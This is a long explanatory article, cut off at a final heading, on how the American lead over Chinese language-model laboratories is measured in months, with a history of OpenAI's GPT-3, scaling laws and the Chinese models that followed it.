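# The American lead in large language models and the part of OpenAI and Anthropic in it

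## What the American lead is and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, write code and operate other software. Since 2020, most of the strongest models have come from a few American companies, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, with Chinese laboratories some months behind. People in Washington cite the size of this lead when they argue over which chips China may buy, and AI companies cite it when they discuss whether they can slow down. Estimates from 2026 range from a gap that has "effectively closed" to one of eight or nine months. Most of this variation comes from differences in how people measure the lead, and little comes from disagreement about how good the models are.

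### How the models work

A network stores what it has learned in parameters, numbers that training adjusts. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. During pre-training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. The network predicts the next fragment of a word, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right fragment more likely. After pre-training, the network can continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions. In post-training, the developer makes it usable by training it on chosen examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 with o1-preview and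 o1-mini, get far more reinforcement learning and learn to work through intermediate steps before they reply.

Both stages use compute, the computing work that goes into training and running a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic calculation. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of models, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. More compute allows for a larger network, more text, more practice and more failed experiments, but the model trained with more compute does not always perform better. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's compute and still clearly outperformed it, because training methods had improved in the two years between them. xAI's Grok 4 probably took several times as much compute as OpenAI's GPT-5 and scored a little lower, though Epoch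 AI labels both compute estimates speculative.

The balance of compute has also shifted from pre-training to post-training. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and should take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training falls from 67% to 7%. She says advanced chips are what Chinese laboratories lack most.

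Some developers keep a model's parameters, also called weights, private and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model; these are called open-weight models. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and most leading American ones are closed, so comparisons of open and closed models are often used to compare China with the United States. This substitution is imperfect because Alibaba offered its Qwen3-Max only as a service, and OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

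Five American and six Chinese laboratories make nearly all the models relevant to this comparison. OpenAI makes the GPT series and the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, makes Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook, made Llama and now makes Muse Spark; and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. In China, DeepSeek sells models under its own name, the retail group Alibaba makes Qwen, and Moonshot AI in Beijing makes Kimi. Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University started in 2019 as Zhipu AI, makes GLM. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao and the Seed models, and MiniMax makes its own series. Europe is well behind. In April 2026, the best model from the French company Mistral AI scored roughly what OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024, according to figures from Epoch AI.

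### Turning scores into months

Comparisons of models start from benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, such as competition mathematics or faults in real software that the model has to repair. Benchmark scores don't measure time, so analysts have to convert them to express the lead in months. They usually define the gap as how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), contrasts this backward-looking gap with a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. From trend lines for July 2026, scaling01 estimated a backward-looking gap of about six months and a forward-looking gap of about eleven. The forward-looking figure is a forecast and may prove wrong. Unless otherwise noted, "gap" and "lag" mean the backward-looking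 measure.

There remains the problem of combining dozens of benchmarks, some easy and some hard, when no model has taken all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles it with a method from school testing, item response theory. Each model gets one number for capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, and the predicted score is

σ(*s* × (*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*).

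A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark should score 50% on it. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases past that point. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The index needs no hand-picked weights, and a model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, though Epoch AI requires results on at least four. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

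American models have set every record on this index since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months over that period, with a range of four to 14 months.

One example shows how to convert a gap in points into months and how accurate the result is. In Epoch AI's figures from around the turn of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had 152.0 points and DeepSeek-V3.2 had 144.6. Both came out in December 2025. The best score had been rising by about 15 points a year, so the 7.4-point gap is worth about six months. This quick estimate is slightly low because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score, 154.0, and measuring from there gives seven and a half months. A slower method is to find the first American model that scored above 144.6, which was OpenAI's o3, and count the time from its release on 16 April 2025 to DeepSeek-V3.2's release on 1 December. This also gives seven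 and a half months.

The agreement owes a little to luck. Epoch AI's margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2 ran from 141.0 to 147.2, a range equal to five months of progress at the frontier. By September 2026, after more benchmark results had come in, Epoch AI had also raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score to 146.5 and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's to 153.1. The lag for one model on one day is therefore accurate to within a couple of months at best, though an average over three years is more reliable.

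The number of months that a point represents also changes. Before April 2024 the frontier rose by about 8 points a year, and at that pace the 7.4 points between GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 would have meant eleven months. A follower can therefore halve its lag in months without gaining a point on the leader, provided that everyone speeds up together. The conversion can also overstate the lag. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average. At the faster pace since April 2024, that would be six or seven months, but Epoch AI puts the delay at four. The figures differ because the frontier moves in jumps, so a straight line through the records gives a different result from a comparison of actual release dates.

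### Why Stanford's figure is so much smaller

The 2026 edition of Stanford University's yearly statistical survey, the AI Index, states that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", as quoted by Tech Jacks Solutions. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the figures behind this claim. As of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard with 1,503 points, 39 points (2.7%) ahead of ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview at 1,464.

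Arena is a website where people type a request, read the answers of two models without knowing which is which, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings of the kind that chess players have, Elo ratings, and on such a scale a percentage has no meaning. Only differences count. Add 1,000 points to every model and nothing about the contests changes, but the 2.7% lead becomes 1.6%; take 1,000 away and it becomes 8.4%. What the difference does fix is how often the leader should win. On the standard Elo formula, where 400 points correspond to tenfold odds, the probability is

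1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Leaving ties aside, voters would prefer Claude Opus 4.6 in about 56 comparisons out of 100. That margin is small and gives Stanford's view some support. For the requests that ordinary visitors bring to Arena, voters like the best Chinese model nearly as much as the best American one. But any strong model handles many of these requests well, and voters can hardly detect differences in abilities that their requests don't use. The ECI draws on hard mathematics and long software tasks, where differences are easier to see. This is also why the AI Index can describe the two countries as having traded the lead several times since early 2025, while no Chinese model has ever led the ECI.

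The Next Web's comparison with the past is weaker still. The 2.7% is a share of an Elo rating, while the May 2023 gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points are differences between benchmark scores. "Collapsed from 31.6 to 2.7" therefore doesn't describe a change in a single quantity.

A later, more striking figure has a different flaw. In October 2026 Mint reported an analysis by Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, that put Chinese models only 3% behind American ones, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The 3% comes from two scores on LiveBench, a benchmark whose questions are regularly refreshed: 81.1 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the Anthropic model ahead of it. LiveBench has a true zero, so the percentage is at least well defined, but scores cannot pass 100 and bunch together as models approach that limit. Measured by points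 lost, 18.9 against 16.6, DeepSeek's model did 14% worse. Neither percentage can be converted into months without a history of how fast LiveBench scores rise.

A test can show only a small gap between two models when both score near its maximum. DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out one day apart in April 2026, scored 97% and 100% on a set of mathematics competition problems, and 90% and 96% on graduate-level science questions. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language they scored 44% and 78%, and on abstract puzzles 46% and 79%. DeepSeek's average score was about 5% lower than GPT-5.5's on the first two tests and 43% lower on the last two.

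### The government tests

Those scores come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the US Department of Commerce. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. After testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. DeepSeek, however, reported that V4 Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months old at the time.

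CAISI's method resembles Epoch AI's but is simpler. It assigns each task a difficulty and each model a capability, and calculates the chance of success as σ(capability − difficulty), with no separate slope. It gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That difference of 460 gives GPT-5.5 roughly fourteen times the odds of solving a given task, a much larger gap than Arena's 56 in 100. CAISI's scale measures success at tasks and Arena's measures readers' preferences, but both compared laboratories from the same two countries within two months of each other.

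CAISI is not a neutral party, since one of its parent agency's aims is to advance American leadership in AI, which makes a large American lead a welcome finding. Several facts still support its result. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the scores, and two of the tests were not public, so it would have been hard for developers to train on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions, so it had not simply set the model up badly. Epoch AI, working separately, gave V4 Pro 149.2 points, just under the 150 for GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old. Epoch's result only partly confirms CAISI's, because the two methods are related and share some public benchmarks.

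CAISI's figure is more open to question as a measure of China as a whole. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out four days before V4 Pro and scored 151.0 on the ECI. The first American model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. China was therefore five or eight months behind in that week of April 2026, depending on which laboratory's model is used for the comparison.

Developers' own figures tend to flatter their models. Z.ai placed the coding ability of GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was then less than three weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model falls well short of even the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test and matches GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months. Such a difference can arise without cheating. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes how many companies buy training data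 aimed at the benchmarks on which they are behind. Their scores on well-known tests then rise faster than their models' ability on tasks that no one has prepared for. American laboratories do this too, so the bias affects both sides of the comparison, but a follower that needs to show it has caught up has a stronger motive.

The lag also differs by field. In cybersecurity, CAISI found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the gap there about four months. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after their release, reached a similar estimate. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed on cyber tasks like closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. This finding covers only cyber tasks, though NDTV presented it in July 2026 as a statement about AI in general. The narrower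 claim is in one way more serious, because breaking into computer systems is among the abilities that governments least want in a model that anyone can download.

### The readings of late 2026

The year's widest swing was on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and averages their results on a chosen set of benchmarks. In July Kimi K3 came third on this index, and scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, the same model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind that month. scaling01 attributes the difference to the makeup of the Artificial Analysis index, in which agent work and short coding tasks counted for 58% and the difficulty of each benchmark was ignored. On this view, the index measures everyday usefulness, which Chinese laboratories had concentrated on. By August, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi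 K3 both scored 60 on the index, and Claude Opus 5 scored 63.

Three months later, the gap was eighteen points instead of three, but Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, adding, among other things, a test of how often a model invents facts. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the November scores as 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro thus scored 13 points lower than its predecessor, Kimi K3, had in the summer. Moonshot's models are very unlikely to have become that much worse, so the drop reflects the new method. The American lead may well have grown too, since the top score rose on what was evidently a harder index, but measuring by how much would require scores for the same models on both versions.

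Tom's Hardware also reports Epoch AI's assessment that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the release of Claude Fable 5.2 has probably widened the gap. Under the backward definition, a new American model does not widen the gap, because it does not change the date on which America first had GLM-5.3's abilities. The lag grows as time passes without a better Chinese model. The same article's figure of nine months is a projection of the lag if tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) slow the Chinese laboratories down. In September, the software organisation Mozilla had estimated three to six months for open-weight models. Six to seven months is the most solid of these recent estimates, and it is almost exactly Epoch AI's average since 2023.

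Part of the impression that China is closing in comes from factors other than model tests. Qian says people in Washington lump the benchmark gap together with China's electricity supply, its engineering graduates and its success in spreading open-weight models. She argues that most of these matter little to the frontier in the short run. Coverage of the AI Index, for example, sets the Arena scores beside China's 69.7% share of AI patents and its nine-to-one lead in new industrial robots, which are real strengths but not measures of model capability.

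### Models that nobody outside has seen

All these lags count from public release, but companies finish models before they release them. If American laboratories hold a model for *a* months before release and Chinese ones for *c* months, the true gap is the published gap plus *a* − *c*. Nobody outside the companies knows *a* or *c*, but some cases give an idea of their size.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it to selected partners. According to Anthropic's documentation, employees had been using a version since 24 February. Claude Fable 5, the first model of similar strength that Anthropic released more widely, came on 9 June, three and a half months after employees started using Mythos Preview. DeepSeek-V3.2's lag of seven and a half months is counted from the release of OpenAI's o3, which Epoch AI's database dates to April 2025. The database dates o3's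 first publication to 20 December 2024, when OpenAI presented results. Counting from that date would increase the lag to more than eleven months, although the version OpenAI released may not have been the one it presented.

The correction probably makes the American lead longer. Longer safety testing at American laboratories could add about a month, according to scaling01's estimate. Legal uncertainty over the most dangerous abilities gave those laboratories another reason to delay releases in 2026. But *c* is not zero, because Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 over what the model could do in cyberattacks. If a Chinese laboratory begins to hold models back for the same reasons as its American rivals, it will look further behind than it is.

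### Whose lead it is

Five laboratories make up the American side, and they have contributed very unequally. The table below shows how many models from each company set an overall record on the ECI, based on scores Epoch AI published from its data of 1 September 2026. The last column gives the total days each company held first place.

| Company | Records | Models | Days in first place, 14 March 2023 to 1 September 2026 |
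|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1, o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 1,020 |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Fable 5 | 208 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 39 |

OpenAI led for 80% of the period and Anthropic for 16%. Google held first place twice, for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and for 23 days in the weeks before Christmas that year. Meta and xAI never led. xAI came closest with Grok 4, which was 0.6 points short in July 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 was within about a point of the record in July 2024, but the company then fell further behind, and its Llama 4 Maverick of April 2025 scored no better than DeepSeek-V3 of December 2024.

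The count makes OpenAI look somewhat stronger than it was. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, and GPT-5 Pro and o3-pro are both more expensive versions of models that already led. A company that releases models often also sets more records than one that waits. Epoch AI's table omits Mythos Preview. At scaling01's estimate of 161 points, it would have taken the record from GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. If it were dated from its internal use in February, GPT-5.4 Pro would never have set a record. Anthropic would then have four records and OpenAI twelve.

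First place has also become much harder to keep. GPT-4 held it for about a year, and o1, which had the next longest stay, held it for a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay at about seven weeks. Of the 17 records after GPT-4, eight were set by OpenAI models that overtook another OpenAI model. The other nine moved first place from one American company to another.

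Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the United States would have had no lead over China at the start of September 2026. If both companies are excluded, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 would have put China ahead for ten weeks from January 2025, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The United States would then have stayed ahead until the summer of 2026, thanks to Google and, for some months of 2025, xAI. That summer, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 points. At the start of September, the best model from the other American laboratories was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 157.1, followed by xAI's Grok 4.6 with 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 with 155.2. The 0.2-point difference between Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.7 Flash is far too small to count as a Chinese lead.

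## GPT-3: how OpenAI took the lead, 2018 to 2021

OpenAI pulled ahead of its rivals with GPT-3, which it presented in May 2020, almost three years before GPT-4 began the company's run of records on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2023. GPT-3 was a text predictor with 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Little in its design was new, and Google researchers had published the underlying architecture in 2017. Google also had its own AI chips, far more money than OpenAI and many of the field's leading researchers.

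### From the transformer to GPT-2

Earlier language networks processed a text one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the previous one. The transformer, which eight Google researchers introduced in June 2017 for machine translation, can process all the words of a passage at once during training. Its central operation, attention, calculates how relevant the other words are to each word, converts these scores to weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those words in proportion to the weights. In "Anna thanked the nurse because she had stayed late", this lets the network use information from "nurse" when it processes "she". Graphics processors (GPUs) are good at such parallel calculations, so developers could train on much more text in the same time.

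OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, used only the decoder half of the transformer, in which each word can draw on earlier words but not later ones. This suits the network to predicting the next word. OpenAI pre-trained it on plain text, then fine-tuned it for each task by continuing the training on labelled examples of that task. GPT-1 showed that one pre-trained network could serve many purposes without a new design for each.

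Google followed with BERT in October 2018, which had about 300 million parameters compared with GPT-1's 100 million. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words in sentences using the words on both sides. That made it very good at classifying texts and finding answers in them, but poorly suited to writing. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), BERT's success set off a "gold rush" towards ever larger language models.

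GPT-2, from February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI's new idea was to skip the fine-tuning and instead describe or imply a task in the input text, which the model then continued. The results were mostly poor. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, GPT-2 answered 4% correctly.

OpenAI carried on with this approach anyway. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gives three reasons. Fine-tuning requires thousands of labelled examples for every new task, and many useful tasks have no such examples. A large network trained on a narrow set of examples may also learn accidental patterns in them and do worse elsewhere. People, by contrast, can usually do a new language task after a short instruction or a couple of examples.

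Fine-tuned models, though, scored higher on the benchmarks of the time. Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, reached almost 37% on Natural Questions after fine-tuning, nine times GPT-2's score. A lab that judged its work by such results had little reason to spend heavily on a general text predictor. This may be why Google didn't build a model like GPT-3 first, although that is an inference from the scores, not Google's own explanation.

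### Scaling laws

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gave OpenAI a way to estimate how much better a larger model would perform. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They also varied the network's depth and width, the length of the passages and the number of passages per training step.

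They measured performance by the loss. If the model gives probability *p* to the token that came next, the loss for that token is −ln *p*, and the model's loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% for the right token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%.

The shape of the network hardly mattered. One with six very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. What mattered was the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D* and the compute *C*. As long as the other two were not holding the model back, the loss followed a power law in each:

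L(*N*) = (*N*₀ / *N*)^0.076

L(*D*) = (*D*₀ / *D*)^0.095

L(*C*) = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.050

*N*₀, *D*₀ and *C*₀ are constants that depend on the text and on how it is divided into tokens. Because the exponents are small, a modest drop in loss requires a large increase in scale. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5% (2^−0.076 ≈ 0.95), and ten times the compute lowers it by only 11%. But the results lay on straight lines when plotted on logarithmic axes, over more than six orders of magnitude. A company could therefore train a series of small models cheaply, extend the line and estimate the loss of a model a thousand times more expensive before paying for it.

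Such an investment still carried two risks. The first was that the line might bend, since a scaling law is fitted to the range that researchers have tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against treating it as a universal theorem, and Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaFLOP/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. (A petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.) The second risk was commercial, because the line predicts loss, and nobody knew which abilities a lower loss would bring or whether anyone would pay for them.

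### What GPT-3 took to train, and the later correction

Kaplan and colleagues also supply the rule that analysts still use to estimate training compute. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs 2*N* operations. Working backwards through the network to find out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much, another 4*N*. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes

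*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 × 10⁹ × 300 × 10⁹ = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,650 petaFLOP/s-days. That is roughly a third of the compute at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their equations to fail, and about a sixtieth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

The training run itself cost a modest sum, roughly 4 to 8 million dollars. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100 chips, which can in theory do 125 trillion operations per second. At a quarter to half of that speed, the run would have taken 1.4 to 2.8 million chip-hours, and a common cloud price in 2020 was 3 dollars per chip-hour. This estimate leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the seven smaller models that OpenAI trained for comparison.

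OpenAI didn't split the compute between parameters and text in the best way. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model five times larger and use only twice as much text. In March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and four times the text. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher. It also outperformed GPT-3, but by the 6*ND* rule it used almost twice as much compute as GPT-3, so only the comparison with Gopher isolates the effect of the split.

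The resulting rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, and GPT-3 was trained on 1.7. Under this rule, a model trained with GPT-3's compute would have had about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to Kaplan and colleagues extrapolating from the early part of training runs, which made large models trained for a short time look better than they were. Their main finding, that loss falls predictably with compute, still held. But for two years the field measured progress by the number of parameters, which hurt Chinese laboratories more than OpenAI.

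### Testing with a few examples

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without changing any of its parameters. In the few-shot setting, they put between 10 and 100 solved examples of a task before the question, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once. They gave a single example in the one-shot setting and only an instruction in the zero-shot setting. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in some of the tests, next to the best result from any earlier system.

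| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| StoryCloze (right ending of a story) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| HellaSwag (plausible next event) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

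Most of the systems in the last column had trained on thousands of examples of the task, and the best earlier systems on TriviaQA and Natural Questions could also look up documents. Surprisingly, GPT-3 beat some of these systems, though not all, when given a few examples. It struggled to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it did badly on some reading-comprehension tests.

The LAMBADA results also show why nobody could have discovered this without paying to train a large model. Brown and colleagues presented the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises, preceded by solved examples. This format lowered the accuracy of their smallest model by almost 20% and raised GPT-3's by 10%. Across 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster with model size than zero-shot scores did. A laboratory that tried the idea only on a small model could reasonably have concluded that examples in the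 text were useless.

GPT-3's scores may be too high, because it was trained on a large part of the web, which contains many of the test questions. OpenAI tried to remove them from the training text, but a fault in the filter left some in, and the company couldn't afford to train the model again. Brown and colleagues measured the overlap and found little effect on most benchmarks, though they marked or withheld some scores. They also left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples or only recognises one from its training. The difference may not matter much to a customer, because either way one model could do many jobs on request.

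### How OpenAI paid for it

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In March 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, which capped investors' returns and passed anything above the cap to the non-profit. OpenAI said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that it had decided to grow much faster than originally planned. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence*, the cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. A cap that high would have little effect unless the company became enormously valuable.

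Microsoft invested 1 billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that the company would probably need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised (Vanian, 2019). In May 2020 Microsoft also announced a supercomputer with about 10,000 GPUs that it had built solely for OpenAI, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on part of a Microsoft cluster. GPT-3's final training run probably cost less than a hundredth of Microsoft's investment, so the investment makes sense mainly as funding for larger successors.

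### The Charter and the staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, a year before it took on investors. The document concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worries that the last stage of development could become a race without time for safety precautions. If another project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

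In the Charter, OpenAI also commits to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence, and expects to need substantial resources to do so. This commitment affected every decision about GPT-2 and GPT-3. The promise to step aside required nothing of the company in 2020, because it would apply only if a rival that OpenAI itself considered safe enough came close to building AGI first. OpenAI still cited both the promise and the profit cap in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as protection against bad incentives. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company's new statement of principles left the promise out, although the Charter on OpenAI's website still contained it in June.

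GPT-2 was the first language model that OpenAI held back. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with automated abuse. A version with 355 million parameters followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explains that by then it had found minimal evidence of misuse and had learned more about beneficial uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford, describes the purpose of the staged release as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

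The absence of misuse may mean that the danger was small from the start or that nine months of preparation helped, so it doesn't settle whether the caution was justified. The release established that a developer could treat publication as a safety decision. With GPT-3, OpenAI went further and kept the model closed, which gave it some control over misuse and a product that competitors couldn't copy.

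GPT-3 was a closed model, and OpenAI didn't offer it in China. These limits on access caused alarm there and gave Chinese laboratories an argument for competing. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) quotes an expert at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed institute, who warned that restrictions on access could become a "technological blockade". The expert also compared the training of large models to an arms race and said that BAAI had a duty to release its own.

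### The Chinese response

Jeffrey Ding and Jenny Xiao, political scientists at George Washington University and Columbia, studied 26 Chinese models from 2020 to 2022. The earliest, from December 2020, had 2.6 billion parameters. Within a year of GPT-3's announcement, a group led by the telecommunications company Huawei presented PanGu-α, with 207 billion. BAAI followed in June 2021 with Wu Dao 2.0, which it advertised as having 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. In December 2021, the search company Baidu and the state-sponsored Peng Cheng Lab introduced ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion parameters. They trained it on both plain text and knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things.

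Compute gives a different picture from parameters. The figures for the Chinese models are based on Ding and Xiao.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training compute (petaFLOP/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3,650 |
| PanGu-α (Huawei and partners) | April 2021 | 207 billion | 796 |
| M6-10T (Alibaba) | October 2021 | 10 trillion | 64 |
| Yuan 1.0 (Inspur) | October 2021 | 245 billion | 4,095 |
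| ERNIE 3.0 Titan (Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab) | December 2021 | 260 billion | 3,634 or 486 |

M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but received less than 2% as much training. It was a mixture of experts, a network that divides many of its parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token. Such a network can have a huge number of parameters while doing little computation per token, so its parameter count isn't comparable with that of GPT-3, which uses every parameter for every token. Wu Dao 2.0 was several models that BAAI had put under one name, including a language model, an image generator and Alibaba's M6. BAAI published no paper that clearly described the version with 1.75 trillion parameters.

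PanGu-α is the most instructive case because its design was closer to GPT-3's. Its developers stopped the training after 40 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had an equation for models that are short of both parameters and text:

L(*N*, *D*) = [(*N*₀ / *N*)^0.8 + *D*₀ / *D*]^0.095

with *N*₀ = 8.8 × 10¹³ and *D*₀ = 5.4 × 10¹³. For GPT-3, the term for parameters is 145 and the term for text is 180, which gives a loss of 1.73. For PanGu-α, the corresponding terms are 127 and 1,350, and the loss is 2.00. Its extra parameters gained almost nothing, while the shortage of text dominated the result. According to the same equation, a model with just 11 billion parameters would have reached a loss of 2.00 if it had trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The constants come from English web text and small models, so they can't predict the actual loss of a Chinese model.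 They do show how little a parameter count meant without the training to go with it, and the information was public fifteen months before PanGu-α appeared.

It is unclear whether ERNIE 3.0 Titan matched GPT-3 in compute. Ding and Xiao cite an estimate by Baidu's researchers that it did, but their own table lists 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, about an eighth of GPT-3's compute. The clearest early match is therefore Yuan 1.0, which the server manufacturer Inspur released 17 months after GPT-3.

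This fits the lag that Ding gave in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview two months after the 2023 study. He said that Chinese laboratories had needed about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on various benchmarks, which is about three times the seven-month average that Epoch AI finds for the period since 2023. The study itself contains no figure in months. It describes the best Chinese models as "not far behind", partly because of their parameter counts and partly because some did well on English benchmarks. Baidu's earlier ERNIE 3.0, for example, set a record on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. But GPT-3 had never held that record, so breaking it did not prove that Baidu had caught up with what made GPT-3 unusual.

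### Why OpenAI was first

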